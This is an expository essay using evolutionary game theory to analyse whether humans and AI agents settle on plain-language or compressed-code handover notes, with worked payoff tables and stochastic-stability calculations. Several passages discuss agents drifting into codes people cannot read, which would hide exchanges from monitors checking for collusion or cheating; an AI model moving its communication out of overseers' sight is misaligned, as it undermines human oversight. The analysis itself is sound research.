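# Which conventions take hold between humans and AI systems

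## Conventions, coordination games and two kinds of learner

A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to, even though another way would also have worked. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is shaking hands instead of bowing. People and AI systems that interact repeatedly also form conventions about how they write to each other, how they divide up a job and who gives way to whom. Evolutionary game theory, the study of how ways of acting spread through a population whose members keep adjusting to one another, can be used to study which of the possible conventions lasts. The convention that lasts may not be the best one available.

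Handover notes are a convenient example. An AI agent here means an AI system, usually a large language model (LLM), that chooses actions in repeated interaction. Agents often work on tasks too long for one session, so an agent writes a short text about what it has learned, and a successor continues from it. Liu (2026) calls this a handoff in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. The successor is sometimes a person. When Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, passes a conversation to a person, a workflow can add an AI-generated summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes similar arrangements at Microsoft and Salesforce. People also write notes for agents, for example to say where things stand when they leave for the day.

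Such notes can be in plain language or in code. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents treat an imaginary cube-shaped alien over a text channel where every character used up time. One agent saw the symptoms and the other knew the treatments. In one run, the agents shortened the instruction to sound a gentle tone at all six of the patient's faces for twelve seconds, starting from the left, to "@L12gA". A pair running a different model used "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" for the same instruction. When the agents had 2,000 characters per round, they kept to English. Codes appeared when the researchers cut the limit to 150 and let the agents discuss their performance between rounds, and even then most runs failed at the task.

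### Lewis's definition

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's 1969 book. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people can fit their actions together for mutual benefit in more than one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007), a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention on his account when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, has much the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the actual one, that people would have wanted to follow on the same terms. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

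The rival regularity makes a convention arbitrary, and the handover codes clearly meet this condition, since separate runs of the same model ended up with different codes. Two of Lewis's other conditions are too strict for a mixed group, a population in which humans and AI agents meet one another. Common knowledge is a demanding requirement even for people, and philosophers such as Ken Binmore have attacked it. Requiring similar preferences would exclude every case in which humans and AI agents rank the conventions differently, as they do in Game 2, a later example. Without these two conditions, a convention is still something each party does because the others do it, when they could all have done something else. The word "expects" in Lewis's definition also needs a reading that fits software. An LLM agent can be said to expect others to follow a convention if its choice depends on their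 choices in the record it is given.

### Game 1

Suppose humans and AI agents in a group meet in random pairs and hand work to each other with a written note. Each member settles on one format for its notes, compressed or plain. A member's payoff is the value of having the job it handed over finished, minus the effort of writing the note. The payoff numbers are illustrative, and in Game 1 they are the same for humans and AI agents.

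| The player's own format | Partner uses compressed | Partner uses plain |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 5 | 0 |
| Plain | 3 | 4 |

A compressed note to a partner who uses the code is quick to write and gets the job done. Two plain writers get the job done too, but spend longer on it. A compressed note is worthless to a partner who reads only plain language, while a plain note to a code user still works, just more slowly. (A person who uses the compressed format needs a glossary or a decoding tool, and the 5 assumes that there is one to hand.)

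A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Compressed is the best reply to a code user (a payoff of 5, against 3 for plain), and plain is the best reply to a plain writer (4, against 0 for compressed). Both-compressed and both-plain are therefore Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. A game with several stable outcomes, in which each player does best by matching the others, is a coordination game. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the general condition. If the four payoffs in the table, read row by row, are a, b, c and d, the game is a coordination game when a > c and d > b.

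Lewis's account requires slightly more than a Nash equilibrium, because a player must also want its partner to conform. Game 1 is a close relative of the stag hunt, in which hunters do best if all of them go after a stag, but any of them can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Seumas Miller argued that hare hunting fails Lewis's test, because a hare hunter gets the same hare whatever its partner does and so has no preference about what the partner does. All-plain passes the test because a plain writer gets 4 from another plain writer and only 3 from a code user.

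Which of the two equilibria is better depends on the standard. The compressed convention is payoff-dominant, or efficient, because every player gets 5 instead of 4. The plain convention is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric two-action game means that its action is the better reply when half the other players choose each action. The average payoff is then (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 for plain and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 for compressed. Plain is also the maximin convention because its worst possible payoff is 3, compared with 0 for compressed.

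The same payoffs determine when the compressed format is worth using. Let x be the share of the others who use it. Compressed earns 5x on average, and plain earns 3x + 4(1 − x), which is 4 − x. Compressed therefore earns more when 6x > 4, or x > 2/3. (In the notation of Mohammadi and colleagues, the threshold is (d − b)/((a − c) + (d − b)), here 4/6.) If players keep moving to their best reply, a group drifts to plain if it starts with less than 2/3 of its members using compressed, and to compressed if it starts with more. The basin of attraction of the plain convention, the set of starting points from which a population drifts to it, is therefore twice the size of the compressed convention's.

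Plain language is the safe choice in Game 1 because almost any reader, human or LLM, can do something with it, so a plain note earns 3 even when it goes to a code user. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents exchange structured data, with fixed fields for things like the departure airport and the cabin class, instead of free text. If code users ran an interface like this that rejected all free text, a plain note to them would earn 0, the threshold would drop to 4/9, and the compressed convention would be risk-dominant as well as efficient.

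### What the labels mean in payoffs

"Efficient" is a claim about every player in the game, and about nobody else.

An AI-favoured convention is one that gives the AI side a higher payoff, or is closer to what AI agents produce unprompted. The payoff is whatever decides which behaviour gets repeated, such as a training score or the operator's bill, so the term does not imply that software wants things. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), for instance, selects compact notations by correct answers per generated token, and a symbol survives if it keeps supporting reliable inference, whether or not it means anything to a person. The two criteria can favour different conventions. The agents of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues wrote English by default and switched to code only under pressure, so English was closer to their habits, but code gave them a higher payoff once characters were scarce.

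A human-legible convention is one that people can follow and check without help from an AI system. Legibility is a property of the convention and does not by itself raise any player's payoff, though players often do benefit from it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) compared ways of passing on interrupted coding work. They found that a raw log saves the successor from rediscovering some things but is bulky and noisy, while notes with a regular structure are easier to check and filter. In Game 1, the plain convention is the human-legible one, but human players still earn more from the code.

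Many of those who benefit from legible notes are outside the coordination game. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability by bystanders as one benefit of a shared code, which is lost when agents move to their own channels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "affected external parties" among the people who should be able to understand how an agent reached its decisions. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post about the GlossoGen work, adds two practical cases: a monitor looking for collusion or cheating, and a person who has to step in for an agent but cannot follow any of its earlier exchanges.

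The table need not show any of this. Suppose an auditor gains 3 from every pair that writes plainly and nothing from a pair that writes in code. The two players together get 10 from code and 8 from plain language, but including the auditor raises the total for plain language to 11. The players' own payoffs haven't changed, so the threshold is still 2/3 and code is still the efficient convention in the technical sense. Legibility can benefit third parties, but players who respond only to their own payoffs will ignore that benefit. A readable note may also not be understood. The product documentation behind *Understanding-First AI Engineering* supports the claim that context reaches the human colleague, but doesn't establish whether the colleague understands it.

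### How people learn, and how AI agents do

The outcome depends on both the payoffs and the players' choice rules. A choice rule is how a player picks its next action from what it has seen, including how often it makes mistakes. The simplest such rule is to always give the best reply to past experience, but people do not seem to follow it very closely.

The evidence comes from a naming game that Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang ran with groups of 24, 48 or 96 people. Players saw a face, proposed a name for it without conferring, and earned a reward if they matched a randomly assigned partner. According to Levitt (2026), in *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can’t Copy*, the groups reached consensus in 20 to 30 rounds whatever their size. Penn Today reports that people first chose among the names at random, weighted by how often each had come up, and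 then committed to one once most of their recent encounters fitted it. A model with this kind of threshold, borrowed from work on how children learn grammar, predicted a player's next choice nearly nine times in ten. A model that copied the last partner was right about eight times in ten, and one that chose the most frequent name was right roughly six times in ten. The last result should concern theorists, because when every name earns the same reward, the most frequent name is the best reply to what a player has seen.

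AI agents adjust in other ways, the fastest of which is through their context, the text a model has available when it produces its next output. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer and showed the newcomer up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on their code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they saw, though some codes were much easier to pass on than others. After the swap, the success rate rose from 85% to 97% with one GPT-5.4 code but fell from 94% to 55% with one Opus 4.7 code.

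Stored memory carries an agent's experience from one session to the next, but some of it is lost. Liu compared a single agent that kept its whole history over eight attempts at a puzzle with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each and inherited a 300-character note. By the end, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four attempts. Where the loss was largest, letting each writer consult the full record rather than only the previous note recovered 70% to 82% of it. Memory designers therefore partly determine how far back an agent's experience effectively reaches.

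Retraining a model changes every agent that runs on it. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) contrast humans, who typically learn from personal experience and the norms around them, with AI systems, which can take in vast datasets and change their behaviour at unprecedented speed. They also criticise existing models of mixed populations for typically treating the artificial agents as independent of one another.

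Many AI agents are copies of one model, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents with a common base model share its blind spots and biases. This can strongly affect conventions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents running on any of five models matched in all of their first twenty interactions, always on the first of the ten names listed, without needing to learn anything about each other. Whether this is a convention is debatable, since a shared habit would produce the same matches even if the agents had no expectations about each other.

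O'Connor (2026) argues in *Convention for One* that individuals have conventions with themselves. For example, a forgetful man who writes "CER" for cereal on his shopping list is coordinating with his later self, who will read it in the shop. A model that leaves notes for its own next session is in much the same position. O'Connor expects such private conventions to be less stable than those of groups, because only one person has to change. Conventions among copies of a single model may well be fragile in the same way.

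### Entrenchment

A convention is entrenched when it takes many errors, a large committed minority or a long wait to displace it. Errors, also called noise, are choices that are not the best reply to experience, whether because of a mistake, an experiment or random sampling. A committed minority is a group of players who stick to one action whatever the others do.

In Game 1 with 31 players, each player faces 30 others. If everyone writes plainly, 21 players must switch to code by error before code becomes the best reply for the rest. If everyone uses code, 11 errors are enough to make plain writing the best reply. The plain convention has a lower payoff but takes more errors to dislodge, which is why it is stochastically stable, meaning it is still observed a positive share of the time in the long run as noise shrinks towards zero. But this reasoning assumes that players err independently.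 If 22 of the 31 players are copies of one model, a single update that switches them all to code has the same effect as 22 errors.

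## How rare errors select one convention in the long run

Comparing 21 errors with 11 is a shortcut for a longer argument that economists worked out in the early 1990s. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability in *Theoretical Population Biology* in 1990. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) used the idea to show which equilibrium of a coordination game a population ends up in. Young's players have no common knowledge and need little rationality. They usually choose the best reply to incomplete information about what others did in the past, but occasionally make a mistake. An LLM agent that reads part of a log and usually responds sensibly would fit this description, so the theory suits mixed groups better than Lewis's definition does.

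### A population that makes mistakes

In Game 1 with 24 players, the state of the group is the number of players who use the compressed format, from 0 to 24. Each round, one randomly chosen player reconsiders its format. With probability 1 − ε it chooses the format that is the best reply to what the other 23 are doing, and with probability ε it chooses the other format by mistake. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

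Without errors (ε = 0), where the group ends up depends on where it started. A plain writer switches to code only if at least 16 of the other 23 players use it, because the threshold of 2/3 lies between 15/23 and 16/23. If everyone writes plainly, or everyone uses code, nobody ever has a reason to change.

If ε is positive, however, enough players could err one after another to take the group from any state to any other, and a finite Markov chain with this property has a single stationary distribution. This distribution gives the share of time the group spends in each state over a very long run, and it is the same for every starting point. When ε is small, the group spends nearly all its time at or near one or the other of the two conventions and very rarely moves between them. Stochastic stability concerns the limit as ε shrinks towards zero. Theorists can study this limit without believing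 that real errors are disappearing, and they do so because the share of time spent at one of the conventions usually approaches 100%.

### Counting errors in Game 1

The resistance of a transition is the number of errors it needs. Moves that follow the best reply have zero resistance. If a transition needs k errors, its probability is roughly proportional to ε^k, so each additional error makes it much rarer when ε is small.

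Suppose everyone writes plainly. The first 16 players to try the compressed code do so by mistake. Each remaining plain writer then sees 16 of 23 others using code and would switch without an error. Each code user sees only 15 others using it and would rather go back to plain, so the group can go either way, depending on who is picked at random. Starting from everyone using code, the group reaches the same point after 8 errors. It therefore takes 16 errors to leave the plain convention and 8 to leave the compressed one. Mohammadi and colleagues give a general formula that produces the same numbers by multiplying the threshold by the size of the group and rounding to a whole number of players.

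It takes fewer errors to move the group from the compressed convention to the plain one than to move it back, so the plain convention is the stochastically stable one. The group writes plainly nearly all the time, even though every player in Game 1 would get a higher payoff under the compressed convention.

For a process this simple, the long-run odds have an exact formula. In the long run, the group moves from any state to the next one up as often as it moves back down, which fixes the ratio between the time it spends in each pair of neighbouring states. Multiplying these ratios from 0 to 24 gives the odds of all-plain against all-compressed as ((1 − ε)/ε)⁸. The exponent is the difference between the numbers of errors needed to switch conventions in each direction, 16 − 8. In a group of six players, those numbers are 4 and 2, so the exponent is only 2.

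| Chance of error (ε) | Odds for plain, 6 players | Odds for plain, 24 players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 to 1 | about 66,000 to 1 |
| 10% | 81 to 1 | about 43 million to 1 |
| 5% | 361 to 1 | about 17 billion to 1 |

Halving an error rate that is already small multiplies the odds by about 4 in the group of six and by about 256 in the group of 24. These odds are based on shares of time over a run that may be far longer than anyone would wait. A group of 24 that starts out using code keeps using it until eight players make errors at the same time. The count also treats every error as equally likely, however much the player loses by making it.

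Mailath and colleagues proved that, in a large enough population, the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in any symmetric two-action game with two strict equilibria, meaning equilibria in which a player who deviates alone is worse off. They also point out that if the two actions have the same worst payoff, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the payoff-dominant one, so the group ends up with the efficient convention. Game 1 meets this condition when the interface rejects free text, because each format then has a worst payoff of 0. Leaving all-plain now takes 11 errors and leaving all-compressed takes 13. The process therefore favours the compressed format, though by a small margin. With 24 players and a 10% error rate, the odds in its favour are 81 to 1.

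### Rooted trees

When there are only two conventions, we can find the one that errors select in the long run by comparing how easily errors dislodge each. With three or more, the easiest way out of one convention may lead to a second, and from there to a third. Young and others handled this with a method from the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, which the analysis of Game 2 also uses.

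In a diagram of the possible transitions, each convention is a point, and an arrow runs from every point to every other, labelled with the number of errors that the transition needs. A rooted tree in this diagram has one convention as its root and exactly one outgoing arrow from each of the other points, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The stochastically stable convention is the root of the tree whose labels have the smallest sum.

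This works because a state's long-run share is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at that state, where each term is the product of a tree's transition probabilities. A tree that requires k errors in total contributes a term proportional to ε to the power k. As ε shrinks, the tree that requires the fewest errors outweighs all the rest. Game 1 has one tree for each convention, and the tree for plain requires 8 errors while the tree for compressed requires 16.

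Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, works through an example with three conventions. Men and women who marry must agree whether the husband, the wife or both will own the property. If they disagree, each gets nothing. A sole owner gets 5 and the spouse gets 1, while joint owners get 3 each. Because men and women are separate populations, the difficulty of switching conventions is measured by the share of one population that has to err.

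Suppose wives own everything and husbands get a payoff of 1. Ownership by the husband would give a man 5, and proposing it becomes his best reply once more than 1/6 of women propose it by mistake. For men to propose joint ownership, 1/4 of women must propose it by mistake. Moving from joint ownership to ownership by either spouse takes errors by 3/8 of one sex.

Each convention is the root of three trees, nine in all. The lowest total resistance of a tree rooted at joint ownership is 1/6 + 1/4, or 10/24. For either kind of sole ownership, it is 3/8 + 1/6, or 13/24. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable. Young's explanation is that lopsided conventions are easy to dislodge because it takes few errors to get the side that does badly to try something else.

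### Groups of unlike learners

All 24 players have followed the same choice rule so far, which is unrealistic for a group of people and AI agents. *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules* (Newton, 2021) studies what happens when players follow different rules. An earlier working-paper version, *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, contains the proofs and examples.

Newton starts from a condition that Marcin Pęski published in 2010. Applied to Game 1, the condition compares two situations. In the first, some players use code and the others write plainly. In the second, everyone who used code in the first writes plainly, and the others may do either. The process is asymmetric towards plain if switches to code in the first situation are never more likely than switches to plain in the second. "Likely" here refers to the number of errors needed, or more generally to how fast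 the probability falls as ε shrinks. Pęski proved that if this condition holds, all-plain is stochastically stable. The proof settled the long-open question of whether the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on every network of interactions when players give best replies and all errors are equally likely.

Best replies with occasional errors pass the test in Game 1. If m of the 23 others use code, a plain writer switches to code without an error when m is at least 16. If m of the others write plainly instead, a code user switches to plain without an error when m is at least 8. Any m that allows the first switch also allows the second, so the rule leans towards plain.

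Newton's contribution was to apply the condition to each player's rule separately. Three theorems follow:

- A player who alternates between several rules that all lean towards plain also leans towards plain.
- If every player's rule leans towards plain, so does the process as a whole, however much the rules differ.
- It makes no difference whether players revise one at a time or simultaneously, provided that those who revise together choose independently.

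Combined with Pęski's result, the theorems imply that all-plain is stochastically stable in any such mixture. The second theorem holds because the process's cost for a transition is the minimum of the players' costs for it, and the minimum of several asymmetric cost functions is also asymmetric. The basic condition guarantees that plain is stochastically stable but allows code to be stable too, while a stricter version rules that out.

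If players respond only to their own payoffs, their rule leans towards plain whenever plain is risk-dominant, as it is in Game 1. This covers many rules, including best replies with equally likely errors, logit choice (under which errors that lose more payoff are rarer), and switching only when the gain exceeds some minimum. So if the people in a group make occasional slips, and the AI agents sample their outputs so that the format with the higher payoff is more probable, plain is stochastically stable whatever the proportion of AI agents, and a designer would not need to know anyone's exact rule to predict this.

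Some rules that ignore payoffs also pass Pęski's test. A conformist, who adopts whichever format most partners use and treats the two formats alike, passes it with equality. People in the naming game of Guilbeault and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, committing to a name once most of their recent encounters fitted it. If conformists join the group, plain remains stochastically stable, but code may be stochastically stable too. In a group of only conformists, both formats are stochastically stable.

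### Rules that do not lean towards plain

Several plausible rules fail the test in Game 1 or are not covered by Newton's guarantees, and some of them are more plausible for AI agents than for people.

A player might instead imitate whoever is currently earning the most, as an agent might if its prompt contained other agents' transcripts and scores. For two common kinds of imitation, Newton shows that a rule leans towards a convention if the convention is payoff-dominant and also earns more in a mismatch. Plain fails the first requirement (4 against 5) and compressed fails the second (0 against 3), so the theorems don't determine which convention imitators favour in Game 1. This gap also matters for humans, since experiments have found that people use a mixture of best replies and imitation.

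The theorems also barely cover players who switch together. Newton allows for coalitions and shows that a coalition leans towards plain if plain is risk-dominant against outsiders and payoff-dominant among the coalition's own members. Plain is not payoff-dominant among the members, so this result doesn't apply, and a large coalition can fail to lean towards plain. Suppose that one operator runs 20 of the 24 players and sets the format for all 20. Under the plain convention, each of them earns 4 per meeting. If they all move to code, each earns 5 with the 19 others and nothing with the remaining four players, which averages 4.13. The operator therefore gains by switching, without anyone making an error. With 19 players, the average would be 3.91 and they would lose by switching. When everyone uses code, no coalition gains by moving to plain.

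Some players act for their partners' benefit. Under the "best friend forever" rule, one of Newton's examples, a player chooses according to how the choice affects somebody else's payoff. An AI assistant trained on its users' ratings may be close to this. Such a rule leans towards plain if plain is better for a partner who is equally likely to use either format. In Game 1, a partner's payoffs add up to 4 if the helper uses plain and 8 if the helper uses code, so the helper leans towards code. Adopting code lowers a plain-writing partner's payoff by 1 but raises a code-using partner's payoff by 5. The switch therefore benefits the partners overall once more than 1/6 of them use code, which means at least 4 of the other 23.

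Suppose that 12 of the 24 players are AI helpers of this kind and the other 12 are humans who respond to their own payoffs. The group now has a third resting point, the split, at which the helpers use code and the humans write plainly. From all-plain, 4 errors by humans are enough to bring the 12 helpers over to code, which makes 16 code users, and the remaining humans can then follow without further errors. Leaving all-compressed takes 8 errors. If helpers make them, each human sees only 15 others using code and can go back to plain, and the last 4 helpers then follow. From the split, 4 errors by humans lead to all-compressed, and 8 errors by helpers lead to all-plain. The minimum number of errors in a rooted tree is 8 for all-compressed and 12 each for the split and all-plain, so the efficient convention is selected in the long run. With 6 helpers and 18 humans, the minimum is 12 each for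 all-compressed and the split but only 10 for all-plain, so plain is selected again. The proportion of AI agents therefore matters a great deal once some players' rules favor code.

Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average payoff with a measure that gives extra weight to good outcomes when a parameter β is positive and to bad outcomes when it is negative. With best replies and equally likely errors, large groups select the payoff-dominant convention if their players are sufficiently risk-seeking and the maximin one if they are sufficiently risk-averse. For Game 1, the formula gives a changeover at a β of about 0.38. A player with this β is quite risk-seeking, valuing an even chance of 5 or 0 at about 3.55, where a risk-neutral player would value it at 2.5. At a β of 1, the share of code users needed to make code the best reply falls from 2/3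 to about 29%.

Any mixture of players below the changeover point satisfies Pęski's condition, so plain remains stable even if some players are much bolder than others. The condition fails when the mixture includes players from both sides of the changeover point. Khan, an economist at Shiv Nadar University, also studies players with different rules and finds that a rule called "extreme optimism" gives a player an advantage. Within the class of rules Khan considers, that player's favourite convention is always among the stochastically stable ones.

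*Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* finds that combining learning styles can produce outcomes that can't be predicted by studying each style alone. This need not contradict Newton's theorems, because the paper analyses dynamics without errors, in which the starting point decides the outcome, while the theorems concern the long run with rare errors. A group whose members learn in different ways could therefore reach an unexpected convention at first, even if the theorems correctly identify the convention it will eventually follow most of the time.

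### When finer reasoning lowers efficiency

In Newton's model, who meets whom is given, and every player has the same two options. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Zucchiatti (2025), in *The structure of interaction and modes of reasoning can shape the evolution*, relax both assumptions. Their players play a stag hunt and choose a location. Interactions are sometimes local, so that each player meets everyone at its own location, and sometimes global, so that each player meets the whole population. "Fine" reasoners can tell the two apart and may act differently in each. "Coarse" reasoners know how often each occurs but must use one action for both. All players choose best replies, apart from errors, which are all equally likely.

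The payoffs in their main example are the same as in Game 1, except that a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 1 instead of 0. The hare hunter in that pair gets 3, two stag hunters get 5 each, and two hare hunters get 4 each. Hunting stag corresponds to using the compressed format, and hunting hare corresponds to using the plain one.

Three long-run outcomes are possible. If interactions are mostly global, the two types settle in different locations. The coarse reasoners always hunt hare, while the fine reasoners hunt stag in local interactions and hare in global ones. If interactions are mostly local, everyone shares a location and the coarse reasoners always hunt stag. The fine reasoners also always hunt stag if they are few, but if they are numerous, they hunt stag in local interactions and hare in global ones.

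Free movement makes stag viable here. Under global matching, a few stag hunters mostly meet players who don't hunt stag. If most interactions are local, one player who strays into an empty location and hunts stag there gives others a reason to follow, because newcomers who also hunt stag earn 5. Earlier models of location choice showed that free movement can lead to the efficient convention.

The effect of adding fine reasoners depends on how local the interactions are. When 20% of interactions are local, coarse reasoners average 4 and fine reasoners 4.2, so the population does slightly better the more fine reasoners it has. When 80% are local, everyone always hunts stag and gets 5 if 20% of the population are fine reasoners, but the average drops to about 4.73 if 90% are. Coarse reasoners then do worst, at about 4.28, because in global interactions they keep hunting stag among people who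 are mostly hunting hare.

Fine reasoners cause this loss by responding sensibly to their circumstances. When they are rare, their best reply is to hunt stag everywhere, because most players they meet globally are coarse reasoners who hunt stag. Once they are common, they mostly meet each other in global interactions, and the safer convention takes over in those interactions for the same reason that plain does in Game 1.

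Bilancini and colleagues proved these results for large populations and vanishing errors, and only for part of the range of possible values. They simulated the rest with 100 players at three locations, where a player revising its strategy picked one at random 10% of the time. The split into separate locations prevailed when up to about 60% of interactions were local. Above that, the population hunted stag everywhere if fewer than half of the players were fine reasoners, and only locally if more than half were. The result therefore doesn't depend on errors being extremely rare.

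The model does not assume that AI agents are the fine reasoners. An agent could adapt a note's format to the reader only if it were told whether the note was for its own team or for a stranger, and the same is true of people. If "local" means a handover within a team and the payoffs are those of Game 1, the model's formulas guarantee that players use code for every handover when more than 80% of handovers are within teams and fewer than a third of players can tell the difference. If more than two thirds can tell, they use code within the team and plain language outside it, while the rest still send code to people who don't use it.

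## What happens when humans and AI systems prefer different conventions

In Game 1, people and AI agents get the same payoffs, and code is better for both as long as people have a decoding tool. Without one, they could easily prefer different conventions. A person has to puzzle over a compressed note, while an agent whose operator pays for every token benefits from short notes. Neary (2012) introduced a model of this kind of disagreement, the Language Game, in *Competing conventions*.

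### Two groups with opposite rankings

The players form two groups. Each player chooses one of the same two actions and must use it in pairwise interactions with every other player, including those in its own group. Every player prefers matching to not matching, but the groups disagree about which action is better to match on. The single-action constraint makes the game more complex than the battle of the sexes, the textbook game in which a couple want to go out together but prefer different outings.

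In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had groups of 20 people play the game for 200 rounds. A member of group A gets α for a match on A's favourite action and 1 − α for a match on the other one, where α lies between 1/2 and 1. Members of group B likewise get β for a match on their own favourite and 1 − β for a match on the other. A mismatch pays nothing. If a share x of the partners of A's members use the other action, A's favourite earns α(1 − x) on average and the other earns (1 − α)x, so A's members switch once x exceeds α. A group with a stronger preference therefore switches only when a larger share of its partners use the other action.

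Neary showed that an equilibrium in which nobody randomises can take only three forms. Two are always equilibria: everyone follows A's favourite, or everyone follows B's. In the third, each group keeps its own favourite, so players match only within their group. This is an equilibrium only if the smaller group's preferences are strong enough, since its members give up a match every time they meet someone from the majority. The two uniform conventions are both Pareto-efficient, meaning that any change that helps one player hurts another, so payoff dominance can't select between them as it selected code in Game 1.

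### Game 2

Game 2 is a Language Game about handover notes. The payoffs are again illustrative.

| Formats used in a meeting | Human's payoff | AI agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 3 | 1 |
| Both compressed | 1 | 2 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 |

Humans prefer the plain convention, which is legible to them, by three to one, while AI systems prefer the compressed convention by two to one. If the two sides use different conventions, neither gains anything. This is harsher than Game 1, where a plain note sent to a code user still did some good.

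Let x be the share of the population that uses the compressed format. A human earns 3(1 − x) from writing plainly and x from using the compressed format, so humans keep writing plainly until x reaches 3/4. An AI agent earns 2x from using the compressed format and 1 − x from writing plainly, so agents keep using the compressed format while x is at least 1/3. If all the agents use the compressed format and all the humans write plainly, x is the agents' share of the population. Separate conventions can therefore persist when agents make up between 1/3 and 3/4 of the population. Below that range, agents meet too few users of the compressed format for it to be worthwhile, and above it, humans meet too few plain writers to keep writing plainly.

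Separation can be stable even when everyone would do better with a shared convention. In a group of 12 humans and 12 agents, each player meets its own kind in 11 of every 23 meetings and earns nothing in the other 12. Humans then average 1.43 and agents 0.96, but they would get 3 and 1 if everyone used the plain convention. If 16 or 17 of the 24 players are agents, both sides would do better if everyone used code. The only exceptions are groups with 13, 14 or 15 agents, where switching everyone to either convention would leave one side worse off than separation does.

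### Which outcome errors select

This example has 24 players, m of them AI agents, with m between 9 and 17 so that the separated state exists. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that everyone reconsiders each round, players count their own action as part of the population, and an indifferent player may choose either action.

Eight errors are enough to leave the all-plain state. A third of the population then uses code, so the agents can switch to it while the humans stay with plain, and the group ends up in the separated state. Leaving the all-compressed state takes six errors. A quarter of the population then writes plainly, so the humans can switch to plain while the agents stay with code, and the group again ends up separated. From the separated state, m − 8 errors by agents reduce the number of code users to eight, and the other agents can then give up code too. Alternatively, 18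 − m errors by humans raise the number to 18, and the remaining humans can then switch to code.

The cheapest route between the two uniform conventions therefore runs through the separated state. The rooted trees follow from this:

- For all-plain, the cheapest tree goes from all-compressed to separated (6) and from separated to all-plain (m − 8), a total of m − 2.
- For all-compressed, it goes from all-plain to separated (8) and from separated to all-compressed (18 − m), a total of 26 − m.
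- For the separated state, it has one arrow from each uniform convention, 8 + 6 = 14.

| AI agents among 24 players | Errors for all-plain | Errors for separated | Errors for all-compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 16 | 14 | 14 | 10 |

The outcome with the smallest total is stochastically stable. This is all-plain when m is below 14 and all-compressed when m is above 14. When m is exactly 14, both are stochastically stable. Separation is never stochastically stable in Game 2, because its total of 14 is always larger than the smaller of the other two totals.

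Humans can thus keep plain language when 11 people face 13 agents, because they care more about the format than the agents do. The dividing line is 14 agents, which is half the population (12) plus the difference between the two counts for leaving a uniform convention (8 − 6). If code gave the agents a payoff of 3 instead of 2, they would adopt it as soon as a quarter of the population used it. Both counts would then be six, the dividing line would fall to 12, and the larger group's preferred convention would take hold.

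Leaving all-plain always takes more errors than leaving all-compressed, 8 against 6, yet all-compressed wins when there are 15 or more agents. This is because the outcome also depends on which convention is easier to reach from separation. With 16 agents, a group that has moved from all-compressed to separation needs only two human errors to return, but eight agent errors to reach all-plain.

Errors select separation only if each uniform convention is easier to leave than to reach from the separated state. Stronger preferences on both sides can make this happen. Suppose humans got 5 from matching on plain and agents got 5 from matching on code, with the other payoffs unchanged. Leaving either uniform convention would then take four errors, so the tree for separation would need only eight. The other two trees would need m and 24 − m, so errors would select separation with 9 to 15 agents. If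 the two sides are similar in size and both care a lot about their format, they may spend nearly all their time without a common one.

Unlike the outcome of Game 1, these figures depend on when players revise their choices. Newton's theorems don't cover Game 2, because the two sides' rules favor different formats. Against partners who are equally likely to use either format, plain earns a human 1.5 instead of 0.5, and code earns an agent 1 instead of 0.5. If only some players revise in a given round, eight humans could try code by mistake and all the agents could follow before those eight change back. With ten or more agents, that makes at least 18 code users, so the remaining humans switch too, and eight errors have moved the whole group from plain to code. Errors by agents open a similar shortcut from code to plain. Counting both shortcuts moves the dividing line from 14 agents to 16, so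 humans keep plain language even when they are a smaller minority.

Neary found that how quickly each group adapts also matters, and that a group never loses by becoming relatively larger or quicker to adapt.

### Separation on networks, and without disagreement

Few people or agents deal with everyone else in an organisation. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) studies games like this one on a network, where players interact only with their neighbours but must use the same action with all of them. Given a map of who hands work to whom, a computer can efficiently find the assignment of formats with the highest total payoff. But that assignment may not be an equilibrium, in which case players would move away from it. Finding the best assignment that is an equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case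 in a reasonable time. The proof uses the Language Game itself, so the result holds even for this simple game.

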